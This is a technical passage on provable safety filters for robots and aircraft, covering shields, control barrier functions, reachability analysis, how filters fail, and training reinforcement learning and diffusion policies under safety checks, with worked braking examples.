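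For the longer term, the engineer adds the new measurement to the data, enlarges the model's uncertainty until it covers that measurement, and recomputes the invariant set and everything proved from it. If the cause is a changed environment, such as stronger wind, the percentages from the earlier tests no longer apply. The absence of alarms proves little, because a monitor tests the model only in the states and actions that occur. For example, a year of gentle braking provides no evidence about how the robot behaves under full braking.

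Errors in perception are harder to notice. If a detector overlooks a glass door, the robot's motion agrees with the model until the robot hits the door. A second sensor of a different type can help reveal such errors. If a laser scanner is accurate to 0.1 m and a camera to 0.2 m, their readings of the same distance can differ by at most 0.3 m. A larger difference proves that at least one of the bounds is wrong. Until someone finds out which, the robot can use the shorter reading and slow down.

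## Checking each action before it is carried out

An engineer can use a conformant model to calculate where a particular action could take the machine, although the model does not help to interpret the neural network. A safety filter makes this calculation for every action the policy proposes, and changes or replaces any action that it cannot show to be safe. The safety proof therefore covers the filter, the model and the simple backup controller that takes over when needed, but not the network.

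In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as the network grows, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain the network.

### Why a filtered robot stays safe

The proof is the induction over time steps described earlier. The robot starts in an invariant set, and the filter accepts an action only if it is certain to keep the robot there under the model. If an action fails this check, the filter applies the backup controller's action instead, which also keeps the robot in the set. The guarantee holds for any sequence of proposed actions, even a random one or one chosen to cause a crash.

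For the robot that drives towards a wall, suppose that full braking always delivers at least 1.6 m/s², the distance reading is wrong by at most 0.1 m, the speed reading is exact, and the robot makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. It is moving at 2 m/s, and the network proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². During the step the robot would cover 0.205 m and reach 2.1 m/s, from which it needs 2.1²/(2 × 1.6) = 1.378 m to stop. With 0.1 m for the sensor error, the filter can accept the proposal only at a measured distance of at least 1.683 m. Other accelerations need less:

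| Acceleration during the step | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Stopping distance from there | Required reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 m/s² (full braking) | 0.192 m | 1.84 m/s | 1.058 m | 1.350 m |
| 0 | 0.200 m | 2.00 m/s | 1.250 m | 1.550 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.203 m | 2.05 m/s | 1.313 m | 1.616 m |
| 1 m/s² | 0.205 m | 2.10 m/s | 1.378 m | 1.683 m |

Sensor error complicates the induction slightly, because full braking can fail the check even when there is enough room to stop. Suppose the filter accepts an acceleration of 1 m/s² at a reading of 1.683 m, but the wall is really 1.583 m away. One step later the true distance is 1.378 m, just enough to stop. If the next reading is 0.1 m too low, it shows 1.278 m, and at 2.1 m/s even full braking fails the check. The filter should still apply full braking, because the previous check proved that braking from this state is enough.

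### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues classify filters by how they handle an unsafe action. Suppose the reading is 1.6 m and the network again outputs 1 m/s², which is too high.

Action replacement substitutes an action that does not depend on the proposed one. In this example, the robot brakes fully and slows to 1.84 m/s or less. The substitute can also be drawn at random from the safe actions, but if the computer has no time to work out which actions are safe, a backup action prepared in advance is the only option.

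Action projection searches for the safe action closest to the one the network proposed. For an acceleration a, the required reading in metres is 1.55 + 0.13a + 0.003125a², which equals 1.6 when a ≈ 0.38 m/s². The robot still accelerates, but less than the network proposed. Accelerating at this rate uses up the whole margin in one step, so only full braking passes the check at the next step.

With action masking, the network can choose only from actions that have already passed the safety check. If its options are the four in the table, the mask leaves only full braking and constant speed. The filter must check every option before the network selects one, and the network must accept a mask. Masking therefore doesn't work with a sealed network that outputs a single command, whereas replacement and projection work with any policy. Masking is also harder when actions vary continuously, because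 the filter has to describe the entire set of safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues propose a simple version that rescales the network's output to fit a box inside that set, but this excludes safe actions outside the box.

It isn't clear which method is best. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* that a replacement action can differ so much from the proposed one that the robot never completes its task. But in the benchmarks by Krasowski and colleagues, which are discussed in "Training a reinforcement learning policy under a safety check", replacement earned more reward on average than the other two methods. All three methods depend on the same safety check, and computing it is the main technical problem.

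### Shields for discrete models

If the model has finitely many states, a computer can find the invariant set by first deleting all states that break a safety rule. It then deletes any state where every available action could lead to a deleted state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states form an invariant set. The filter, called a shield in this case, allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

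Suppose the robot's distance to the wall is a whole number of cells and its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one, and then it moves at the new speed. A negative distance means a crash. In the first round, the computer deletes the state with distance 0 and speed 2, because the robot hits the wall even if it slows to speed 1. It keeps the state with distance 2 and speed 3, because braking leads to distance 0 and speed 2, which isn't a crash. In the second round, it deletes this state too, because the state that braking leads to has been deleted. When the process stops, the robot may travel at speed 3 only with at least 3 cells in front of it, and at speed 2 only with at least 1.

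The same procedure can cover unpredictable surroundings by treating them as an opponent. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone flying between buildings in a southwest wind, which may turn a move north into a move northeast. The computer deletes a cell if, whatever action the drone takes there, the wind could push the drone into a building or a deleted cell, regardless of how likely that is.

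The computing time grows only linearly with the size of the model, but the model can be enormous. Nine variables with ten values each give a billion states. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states and that real applications may need far more. Engineers therefore leave out of the model everything that does not affect safety.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a learning algorithm that has to run a hot-water tank economically without knowing how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and every valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield needs no model of the heater, which helps keep the game used to compute it to only 602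 states. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres before the valve may close again.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation as long as the real environment is consistent with the model. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action would create a risk of violation that no later action could remove. A coarser model is consistent with more such environments, so it makes the shield stricter.

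When no action is safe against every response, Könighofer and colleagues use a probabilistic shield. It permits an action if the risk of a violation over a fixed number of steps stays within a limit, assuming the policy acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the policy doesn't, the actual risk can exceed the limit. Suppose one action causes a crash with probability 10%, another never does, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield permits the risky action every time, because the policy could always choose the safe one afterwards. A policy that always takes the risky action crashes within four steps with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

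### Control barrier functions

Robots have continuous speeds and positions, and for them an engineer can sometimes write the invariant set as a formula. A control barrier function h is positive inside the set, zero on its border and negative outside. For the braking robot,

h = d − v²/(2 × 1.6),

where d is now the reading minus 0.1 m. The value of h is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. To keep the robot in the set, the filter limits how fast h may fall:

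dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set h may fall quickly. On the border it may not fall at all, so the robot cannot cross it.

The function h for the robot changes at the rate −v(1 + a/1.6), where a is the acceleration. If the engineer chooses α(h) = 5h, the condition becomes

a ≤ 1.6 × (5h/v − 1).

At 2 m/s and a reading of 1.6 m, h is 0.25 m and the filter requires braking of at least 0.6 m/s². The filter starts to limit the proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² at a reading of 2.0 m, whereas the one-step check doesn't intervene until 1.683 m. A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly.

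Machines with several motors need an optimiser. If the dynamics have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the vector of motor commands, then at each step the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

with u within the motors' limits. Here ∇h is the gradient, which describes how h changes with each state variable. This is a quadratic program: the objective is quadratic and, because u enters the dynamics linearly, the constraint is linear. Computers solve such problems quickly and reliably. If a disturbance also acts on the machine, the constraint must hold for all its possible values. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, it is enough to check the corners if the disturbances form a polytope, a shape with flat faces.

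A digital controller holds each command for a whole time step, and the discrete-time version of the condition takes this into account:

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ)h(xₖ), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

After k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. With γ = 1, the robot may use all its margin in one step, and the filter lets it brake at 0.38 m/s², as projection did above. With γ = 0.5, it must keep at least half its margin and brake at 0.59 m/s² or more. But the new state often depends nonlinearly on the action, and then the problem is no longer a quadratic program.

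Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where people anywhere can upload programs to control a group of small robots. The operators can't verify every program, so this kind of filter, a quadratic program with control barrier functions, changes the commands just enough to prevent collisions. Suitable barrier functions are easy to find because the robots' motion model is simple.

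For most machines, finding h is the hard part. In the wall example, simply setting h = d does not work. Its rate of change, −v, does not depend on the acceleration, so the filter cannot use the condition to determine how hard to brake. Kochdumper and colleagues add that moving obstacles make h harder to find, and that the resulting sets often leave out many safe states.

### Simulating a backup manoeuvre

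An engineer who can't describe a large invariant set can often describe a small one, such as "standing still without touching anything". The filter can then check at each step whether a backup manoeuvre would bring the robot there safely. Hobbs and colleagues give the procedure:

1. Predict the state after one step with the proposed action.
2. From that state, simulate the backup controller for a fixed number of steps.
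3. Accept the proposal if every simulated state obeys the safety rules and the last one lies in the small invariant set.
4. Otherwise, apply the backup controller's action now.

Hobbs and colleagues first present this for a machine whose motion the model predicts exactly. For a real machine, the filter computes the reachable set at each step instead of a single state. If the robot accelerates at 1 m/s² for one step and then brakes at somewhere between 1.6 and 2 m/s², it stops between 1.31 and 1.58 m further on, so the wall must be more than 1.58 m away.

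Some machines can't stop safely, so their small invariant set must be based on a motion, such as a circular flight path for a fixed-wing aircraft or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. A larger set shortens the simulated manoeuvre, which saves computing time and gives errors in the model less time to grow.

The backup controller can be a black box, because the filter checks each manoeuvre before relying on it. If the controller finds no new safe manoeuvre, the robot completes the last one that passed the check, as in Selim and colleagues' method. Other filters use model predictive control, in which an optimiser searches for a suitable sequence of actions at each step. Krasowski and colleagues describe the same fallback for these filters.

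For projection, Kochdumper and colleagues compute the reachable set for all actions at once, keeping the action as a variable. In the braking example, the expression 1.55 + 0.13a + 0.003125a² similarly gives the required distance for any acceleration a. Their sets, called polynomial zonotopes, extend this to several dimensions and include measurement errors and disturbances. To avoid an obstacle with flat faces, the reachable set must lie entirely on the outer side of at least one face. The optimiser must choose that face as well as the action, which requires mixed-integer optimisation, a slower method than quadratic programming.

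### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call such systems runtime assurance, and they use them with human pilots as well as computers. In the best-known case, described by Hobbs and colleagues, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

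The system simulates this recovery manoeuvre continuously and starts it if the predicted path, plus a safety buffer, meets the terrain. This is action replacement with a fixed backup manoeuvre. It is also an example of a Simplex architecture, which has a main controller, a backup controller, a monitor and a switch between the two controllers. ASTM, a standards body, has published a standard for this kind of runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft.

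The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and whenever a component it relies on has failed, so it doesn't provide a hard guarantee against hitting the ground in every situation. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless consider this ranking critical to the system's acceptance, because pilots can switch the system off.

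To decide how late the system should act, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From these tests, the designers set the limit at 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery would still succeed. An alert pilot would already have reacted by then, so the system does not interfere.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible invariant set, so a filter based on it intervenes only when it has to. The calculation assigns each state x a value V(x), the smallest distance to a rule violation that will ever occur if the controller always acts as well as possible and the disturbance always does its worst. States with V ≥ 0 form the set. In discrete time, the computer starts with V₀(x) = l(x), the current distance to a violation, and repeats

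Vₙ₊₁(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of Vₙ(f(x, u, w)) }

until the values stop changing. Here u is the action, w the disturbance and f the dynamics. This is the elimination procedure for shields with distances in place of a yes or no. In continuous time, the repeated step becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

For the wall, l equals d. The best action is full braking, the worst disturbance weakens it to 1.6 m/s², and the robot is closest to the wall when it stops. This gives V = d − v²/3.2, the same function used as the control barrier function. The Hamilton-Jacobi method has the advantage of finding such a function automatically, even for sets with complicated shapes.

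It usually needs a grid over all state variables. With 100 points per variable, the robot's two variables require 10,000 values, and four variables require 100 million. Six require a trillion values, which take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each and must all be updated many times. A six-joint robot arm has twelve variables, so its grid would have 10²⁴ points. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four state variables, except for systems with special structure. The computation for most set-based reachability methods, such as the one by Kochdumper and colleagues, grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but these methods cannot represent every shape and do not find the largest invariant set.

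In the systems that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the computer solves the equation in advance. While the machine runs, the network acts freely as long as the machine's state is inside the set. When the state reaches the border, the filter applies the best action found for that state. Kochdumper and colleagues note that each obstacle needs its own calculation, which makes the method hard to use in cluttered surroundings.

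### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

A proof with symbols needs no grid. Fulton and Platzer write theirs in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that alternate between a computer's decisions and physical motion. For the braking robot, their claim about the car and the obstacle takes roughly this form:

d ≥ v²/(2B) → [(decide; drive)*] d ≥ 0.

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that what follows holds after every possible run. In "decide", the program picks an action that passes the check, and in "drive", the robot moves for at most T seconds. The proof is the same induction used for the filter, written in a form that a machine can verify. It needs an invariant, here d ≥ v²/(2B), and the theorem prover must show that the invariant holds at the start, that one round of deciding and driving preserves it, and that it implies d ≥ 0.

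The theorem holds for all positive values of B and T, so an engineer can reuse it for a robot with different brakes. It also covers every moment within a time step. But someone usually has to find the invariant by hand, which can be very difficult for a robot arm in contact with objects.

Fulton and Platzer turn the proved condition into a monitor that masks actions, so in each state the policy can choose only actions that pass. Their original guarantee requires a correct model. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a later version allows several candidate models and holds as long as at least one of them is correct at all times.

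### How filters fail

A filter can fail in operation even if its proof is correct, usually because the software or the machine violates one of the proof's assumptions.

A safety rule can leave the robot with no allowed action, even if it keeps the robot farther from the wall than its stopping distance. Take the rule "stay at least 0.7 seconds away from the wall", or h = d − 0.7v ≥ 0. At 2 m/s, this keeps the robot at least 1.4 m away, and it needs 1.25 m to stop. At exactly 1.4 m, h = 0 and must not fall, so the robot has to brake at 2/0.7 = 2.86 m/s² or more. The brakes guarantee only 1.6 m/s², so the quadratic program may have no solution. To prevent this, Hobbs and colleagues require that every state in the set has some action, within the motors' limits, that satisfies the barrier condition. Engineers should prove this before deployment. If the solver reports "infeasible" while the robot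 is running, a separate backup controller has to take over. In this example, full braking would still stop the robot in time.

Two filters that are each correct alone can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and about to leave its permitted area. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground by crossing the boundary. A single filter for both rules can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but it costs more to develop.

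**Violations between time steps.** The continuous barrier condition limits how fast h falls only at the moment of the decision, but the robot holds its command for the whole step. With α(h) = 10h, a speed of 2 m/s and a reading of 1.6 m, the condition allows an acceleration of 0.4 m/s². After 0.1 seconds h is −0.0025 m, just outside the invariant set. With α(h) = 20h the condition allows 2.4 m/s², and one step later the robot may be 0.28 m short of its stopping distance. Checking a simulated backup manoeuvre only at separate points along its path leaves a similar gap, since the robot may clip a corner between two of them. A negative h in the log, although every check passed, is a sign of this failure. The discrete-time condition prevents this failure for the braking robot. Other systems may need reachable sets that cover the whole interval between steps, or an extra margin.

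A safety filter can approve an unsafe action if its calculation takes too long. Suppose the filter needs 0.1 seconds to approve an acceleration of 1 m/s² when the robot's measured distance from a wall is 1.683 m, and the robot keeps moving toward the wall at 2 m/s while it waits. When it starts to accelerate, it is 0.2 m closer to the wall than the check assumed. Even if it brakes fully right after that step, it can hit the wall at 0.8 m/s. The filter should predict where the robot will be when the command takes effect and check the action from that position. It also needs a deadline after which the backup controller takes over automatically. Missed deadlines in the log warn that the filter is running too slowly. Average computing times can't show that the deadline is long enough, because a single slow calculation can cause a crash.

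If a filter keeps overriding the network, the filter's bounds may be too wide or the network may be bad at its task. Hobbs and colleagues suggest recording how often the filter intervenes, how much it changes the commands, and how close the machine is to danger each time. Frequent interventions far from any obstacle suggest that the filter is too cautious. Unnecessary interventions also affect safety, because people switch off systems that annoy them. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn off the ground-collision avoidance system.

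Replacement filters can also chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. If the network always commands acceleration, the robot brakes fully, gains a little margin, accelerates, and brakes again. This wears out the actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. Hobbs and colleagues list several remedies, such as blending the two commands near the border or keeping the backup controller in control until the machine meets a separate release condition. Barrier functions usually give a smoother response but require more computation.

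**A robot that stands still.** Suppose the robot's charging dock requires it to stop 0.05 m from the wall. Because the sensor may be wrong by 0.1 m, the filter blocks all forward movement at a reading of 0.1 m. If the sensor is accurate, the robot stops 0.05 m short of the dock and stays there until its battery is empty. The robot has broken no safety rule, and the proof remains valid. The log will show a speed of zero while the network keeps outputting commands to move and the filter keeps blocking them. A more accurate sensor at close range would solve this problem, but diffusion policies can get stuck behind a filter for other reasons (see "Keeping a robot safe and able to finish its task under a diffusion policy").

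A safety rule forbids bad events, so it does not cover a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching its dock. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shield can help by blocking actions that lead to states from which the robot cannot reach the dock, such as having an empty battery far away from it. To prove that the robot arrives, an engineer must also assume something about the policy, for example that it keeps trying different actions at random.

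## Training a reinforcement learning policy under a safety check

A safety filter works with any policy, so an engineer can keep it on while a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the network. Every action the robot tries then has to pass the check, including the nearly random ones at the start of training. But the filter often replaces the action the network proposed, and this affects what the algorithm can learn.

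### Why penalties and cost limits give no hard guarantee

Constrained reinforcement learning tries to keep a policy safe without a filter. It maximises the expected return J_r subject to J_c ≤ d, where J_c is the expected total cost of an episode (one run of the task) and d is a limit. If d is 0.1 and a collision has a cost of 10, a policy that crashes in one episode out of 100 has an expected cost of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so it meets the limit exactly. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) point out in *Safe Score Matching* that even the best possible solution of such a problem can meet the limit while individual episodes break the safety rule.

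The usual algorithm turns the limit into an adjustable penalty. It maximises J_r − λ(J_c − d), raising λ while the measured cost is above the limit d and lowering it when the cost is below. The penalty therefore grows only after the robot has caused some damage. Rare accidents may not affect training at all. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 episodes and training lasts 3,000 episodes, the chance that no crash occurs is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74%. In that case, the training data contain no crash to penalise, however large λ is.

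Results vary widely between tasks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) trained two constrained methods in simulation. On an easy obstacle course, both had a measured safety probability of 100% at the end of training. On a road with a speed limit, one reached 97.4% and the other 0%.

### The filter as part of the environment or of the policy

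The induction from the previous section holds for any sequence of proposals, so it also covers training with a filter in the loop. The engineer must still decide how the learning algorithm should account for the filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this for filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one.

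Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates Q(x, u), the return to expect after taking action u in state x. If the policy π outputs one definite action per state, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

∇θJ = E[∇θπ(x) · ∇ᵤQ(x, u)].

The second factor gives the change in the action that would raise the return, and the first gives the change in the parameters that would produce that change in the action.

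In the first arrangement, the filter counts as part of the environment. The critic receives the proposed action and has to learn from data that the robot may take a different one. The learning algorithm needs no changes and keeps any guarantees it has about learning. In the second, the filter Φ counts as the last layer of the policy. The critic receives only the safe action Φ(x, u), and the algorithm differentiates through the filter, which adds a factor ∇ᵤΦ to the formula. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases, but training may not reach it.

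### Action aliasing

At a reading of 1.6 m, the braking robot's projection filter changes proposed accelerations of 0.5, 0.9 and 1 m/s² to 0.38 m/s². The robot moves identically and collects the same reward in each case, so the algorithm cannot determine which proposal is better. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

With several motors, aliasing occurs along particular directions. Let b be an action on the border of the safe action set, and let n be a direction that points straight out of the set at b, meaning that n · (a − b) ≤ 0 for every safe action a. Take the unsafe proposal u = b + ζn with ζ > 0. Its squared distance to any safe action a is

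‖u − a‖² = ‖b − a‖² + 2ζ n · (b − a) + ζ²‖n‖².

The first two terms are never negative, and both are zero at a = b. The closest safe action is therefore b for every value of ζ, so all proposals along this line produce the same motion.

Suppose a drone's command consists of a forward speed u₁ and a sideways speed u₂, and the filter limits u₁ to 1 m/s. The expected return from an executed command is −(u₁ − 0.5)² − u₂², so the best command is (0.5, 0), which is safe. The network proposes (3, 0.5) and the drone executes (1, 0.5). At that point the gradient of the return is (−1, −1), so both speeds should fall. But a small change in the proposed forward speed leaves the executed one at 1 m/s, so the factor ∇ᵤΦ is

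| | Change in proposed u₁ | Change in proposed u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on executed u₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on executed u₂ | 0 | 1 |

and the gradient that reaches the network is (0, −1). Training corrects the sideways speed and leaves the forward proposal at 3 m/s. The drone ends up flying at (1, 0), with a return of −0.25 instead of 0. If the filter also limited u₂ and the proposal exceeded both limits, every entry would be zero and the network would learn nothing from that state.

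Treating the filter as part of the environment leads to the same result if the critic is perfect, because Q is then flat along the outward direction. In practice the critic is approximate, and its errors can leave enough slope to move the policy. When the filter is part of the policy, the zeros in ∇ᵤΦ are exact, so Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more harm in that case.

For some algorithms the choice makes no difference. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements produce identical updates when an algorithm, such as A2C, samples its actions from a distribution and uses a critic that evaluates states rather than actions.

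### Remedies for aliasing

The common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, usually

w‖u − Φ(x, u)‖²,

with a weight w chosen by the engineer. For the drone and w = 1, the proposal of 3 m/s costs (3 − 1)² = 4 and one of 2 m/s costs only 1, so the algorithm can tell them apart again. A constant penalty for every intervention would not separate them. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often beat constant ones, a result that Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig confirmed on real quadrotors in 2025.

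If the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot compensate for the zeros in ∇ᵤΦ. Earlier authors instead added the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss. This pulls the proposed action only as far as the border of the safe set, even if the best action lies further inside. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties, so it can also lower the value of a safe action that would lead to interventions later.

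They tested these methods on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a point mass that navigates around obstacles, and the energy management of a building. For each method they trained seven policies and reported the best of four penalty weights. With TD3, an algorithm whose policies output one definite action, the results were as follows:

- Without remedies, the filter worked better as part of the environment on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. With the filter in the policy, several training runs never converged.
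- Both remedies for a filter in the policy improved performance on all four tasks. The extra critic did better on three of them and the simple loss on the navigation task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles.
- On each task, at least one of these improved versions matched or beat the penalised version with the filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

With A2C, the penalty clearly helped on the pendulum and the quadrotor but slightly reduced performance on the navigation task. Too large a penalty weight can also hurt performance, as it did on the pendulum with TD3. Markgraf and colleagues consider treating the filter as part of the environment a strong starting point, especially when a good weight is hard to find.

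### Which kind of filter trains best

The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues was an early attempt to compare replacement, projection and masking under equal conditions. They trained policies with five reinforcement learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. All three methods checked actions against a control invariant set computed beforehand, and none violated the safety rule. Replacement, the simplest to build, performed best on average across the five algorithms. Penalising each intervention improved training further.

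The ranking may be specific to such tasks. In both, the machine should stay near an equilibrium, which is also the safest place, so a substitute action that steers it back towards the middle of the safe set also helps with the task. Such an action would not help a robot that has to work close to a wall. The later results of Markgraf and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since the best remedy for aliasing also depended on whether the safety and task objectives were aligned.

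### Learning the model during training

These comparisons assumed a known model of the machine. Goodall's method, recovery-based shielding, learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes while the policy trains. It starts with a linear backup controller and an invariant set, which the machine never leaves under that controller. Like the filters in the previous section, the shield simulates and checks an N-step backup manoeuvre at each time step. For each step of the manoeuvre, the Gaussian processes predict an ellipsoid of likely states, which replaces the reachable set.

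The policy learns from short simulated runs inside the Gaussian process model, without the shield. Different unsafe proposals have different simulated outcomes, so the shield causes no aliasing. A simulated run ends at its first violation and earns no further reward.

Goodall's first theorem shows that if the chance of failing to return to the invariant set is at most εₜ at each step t, the chance of a violation during the whole run is at most the sum of the εₜ. With εₜ = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the run is safe with probability at least 90%. A second theorem gives conditions under which the shield's check establishes the bound εₜ. The dynamics must have a Lipschitz constant, the Gaussian processes' error bounds must be correct, and the predicted distributions must be close enough to Gaussian to ignore the difference. Goodall supports the last condition with experiments, not a proof.

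Another weakness is that Goodall sizes the ellipsoids with the formula for a single normally distributed variable. In several dimensions, an ellipsoid of that size contains less of the distribution. With 11 state variables and εₜ = 0.0001, it leaves out about 24%. The chance of crossing any one flat boundary at one predicted step is still at most 0.0001, but these chances add up across several boundaries and N steps. The 90% therefore looks too optimistic as a proven bound.

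At the end of training, the shielded policies had a measured safety probability of 100% on all ten tasks. Violations occurred early in training because the Gaussian processes were not yet accurate. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot earned 1,000 points for staying upright for 1,000 steps. Goodall attributes the constant intervention to the backup controller and the small invariant set, which are hard to improve for machines that make and break contact with the ground.

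### What remains proved when the filter is removed

Some engineers want to use the filter only in training, for example to save computing time on the robot. This removes the hard guarantee, because the induction relies on a check at every step. Aliasing can also leave the trained policy unsafe without the filter. With a projection filter and no penalty, a policy that proposes 1 m/s² in every state earns exactly the same reward as one that proposes the filtered action itself. Training therefore does not favor the second policy, even though the first drives into the wall once the filter is removed.

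A penalty makes the second policy more attractive, but only on average and only in the states visited during training. Goodall also tested the learned policies without the shield and found that they were still unsafe at the end of training.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to run without a safety filter once deployed. During training, a filter based on a control barrier function corrects the policy's actions, and an additional reward term favours actions that satisfy the barrier condition. The trained policy ran without the filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. This is good evidence that a network can learn much of a filter's behaviour. The paper's theorem concerns how to apply a continuous-time filter in discrete-time simulation, and does not cover the network on its own.

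An engineer who removes the filter needs new evidence about the finished network, either a proof about its outputs or a statistical bound from fresh test runs. Training logs are a poor substitute for these runs because the policy was still changing when the logs were recorded.

### Diffusion policies with learned reachability critics

Reinforcement learning can also train diffusion policies, which is useful when the safe actions form separate groups. Differentiating through all the denoising steps takes a lot of computation, so two methods from 2026 instead use critics to compute training targets for the denoising network. Both include a safety critic based on reachability.

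Li and colleagues' method, Safe Score Matching, trains a critic, Q_h(s, a), to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value. The critic estimates the worst violation that will occur if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. Positive values mean violations here, the reverse of the earlier sign convention, so a state counts as safe if some action has a Q_h of at most zero. If the state and the action are both estimated to be safe, the training target moves the action towards higher reward. If the state is estimated to be unsafe, the target moves the action towards a smaller violation.

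Two theorems give the exact form of this target, which is what the network should learn in one update if the critics are held fixed. They don't show that the critics are correct, and a small error can matter. Suppose the braking robot is 1.55 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and the action is to accelerate at 1 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. It then has 1.345 m left and needs 1.378 m to stop, so the true Q_h is +0.033 m. A critic that is 0.05 m too optimistic outputs −0.017 m, which wrongly marks the action as safe, and training steers the policy towards it even though it makes a crash unavoidable.

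Li and colleagues prove that a margin would prevent this. If the critic's error never exceeds ε, every action with a learned Q_h of at most −ε is truly safe. With ε = 0.05 m, the action above would fail the test. But they have no way to establish ε, which they call an open challenge, and they set the margin to zero in their experiments. The proof also applies to the test on the critic's output, not to the denoising network, which only approximates the target that the test selects.

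Their measurements are encouraging all the same. On two simulated tasks with a speed limit, the cost is the number of steps above the limit, averaged over five training runs per method:

| Method | What it limits | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | Expected cost | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| ALGD (diffusion policy) | Expected cost | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
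| RAC | Worst violation | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| RESPO | Worst violation | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| Safe Score Matching | Worst violation | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

CAL and ALGD trained policies against a budget of 25 steps per episode. On HalfCheetah, two of RAC's five policies broke the limit at almost every step, which shows that a reachability objective does not protect the system if learning goes wrong. Safe Score Matching had a mean cost of 0.5 on Swimmer, which could include violations in as many as half of the episodes. Its cost was highest during the first 100,000 training steps, when a filter would have been most useful.

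In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) use a critic that predicts the first safety violation. A run whose first violation is T steps ahead counts as γᵀ, a run with no violation counts as zero, and the critic estimates the average over possible runs. With their setting of γ = 0.9, a certain violation ten steps ahead has a value of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, the same as a 35% chance of an immediate one, so the output is not a probability of failure. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of this value from the reward. It then samples 32 candidate actions per state and trains the diffusion policy to reproduce the higher-scoring ones more often.

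The method was tested on ten simulated tasks. It had higher returns and lower costs than the comparison methods on two circling tasks, while some of those methods did better on two of the walking tasks. Simsir and colleagues describe their critic as a learning signal, not a safety certificate, and their theorems fit that description. One shows that a constant multiple of the accumulated penalties is an upper bound on the future cost, excluding the immediate cost. It assumes that the critic is exact for the current policy, but the real critic learns from stored data that older policies produced. Another shows that reweighting the candidates never lowers their average score, but that score also comes from a learned critic.

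A third result concerns the measured cost itself. After N adjustments of the penalty weight λ, the average of the measured costs is at most

d + d(λ_max − λ₀)/(ηN),

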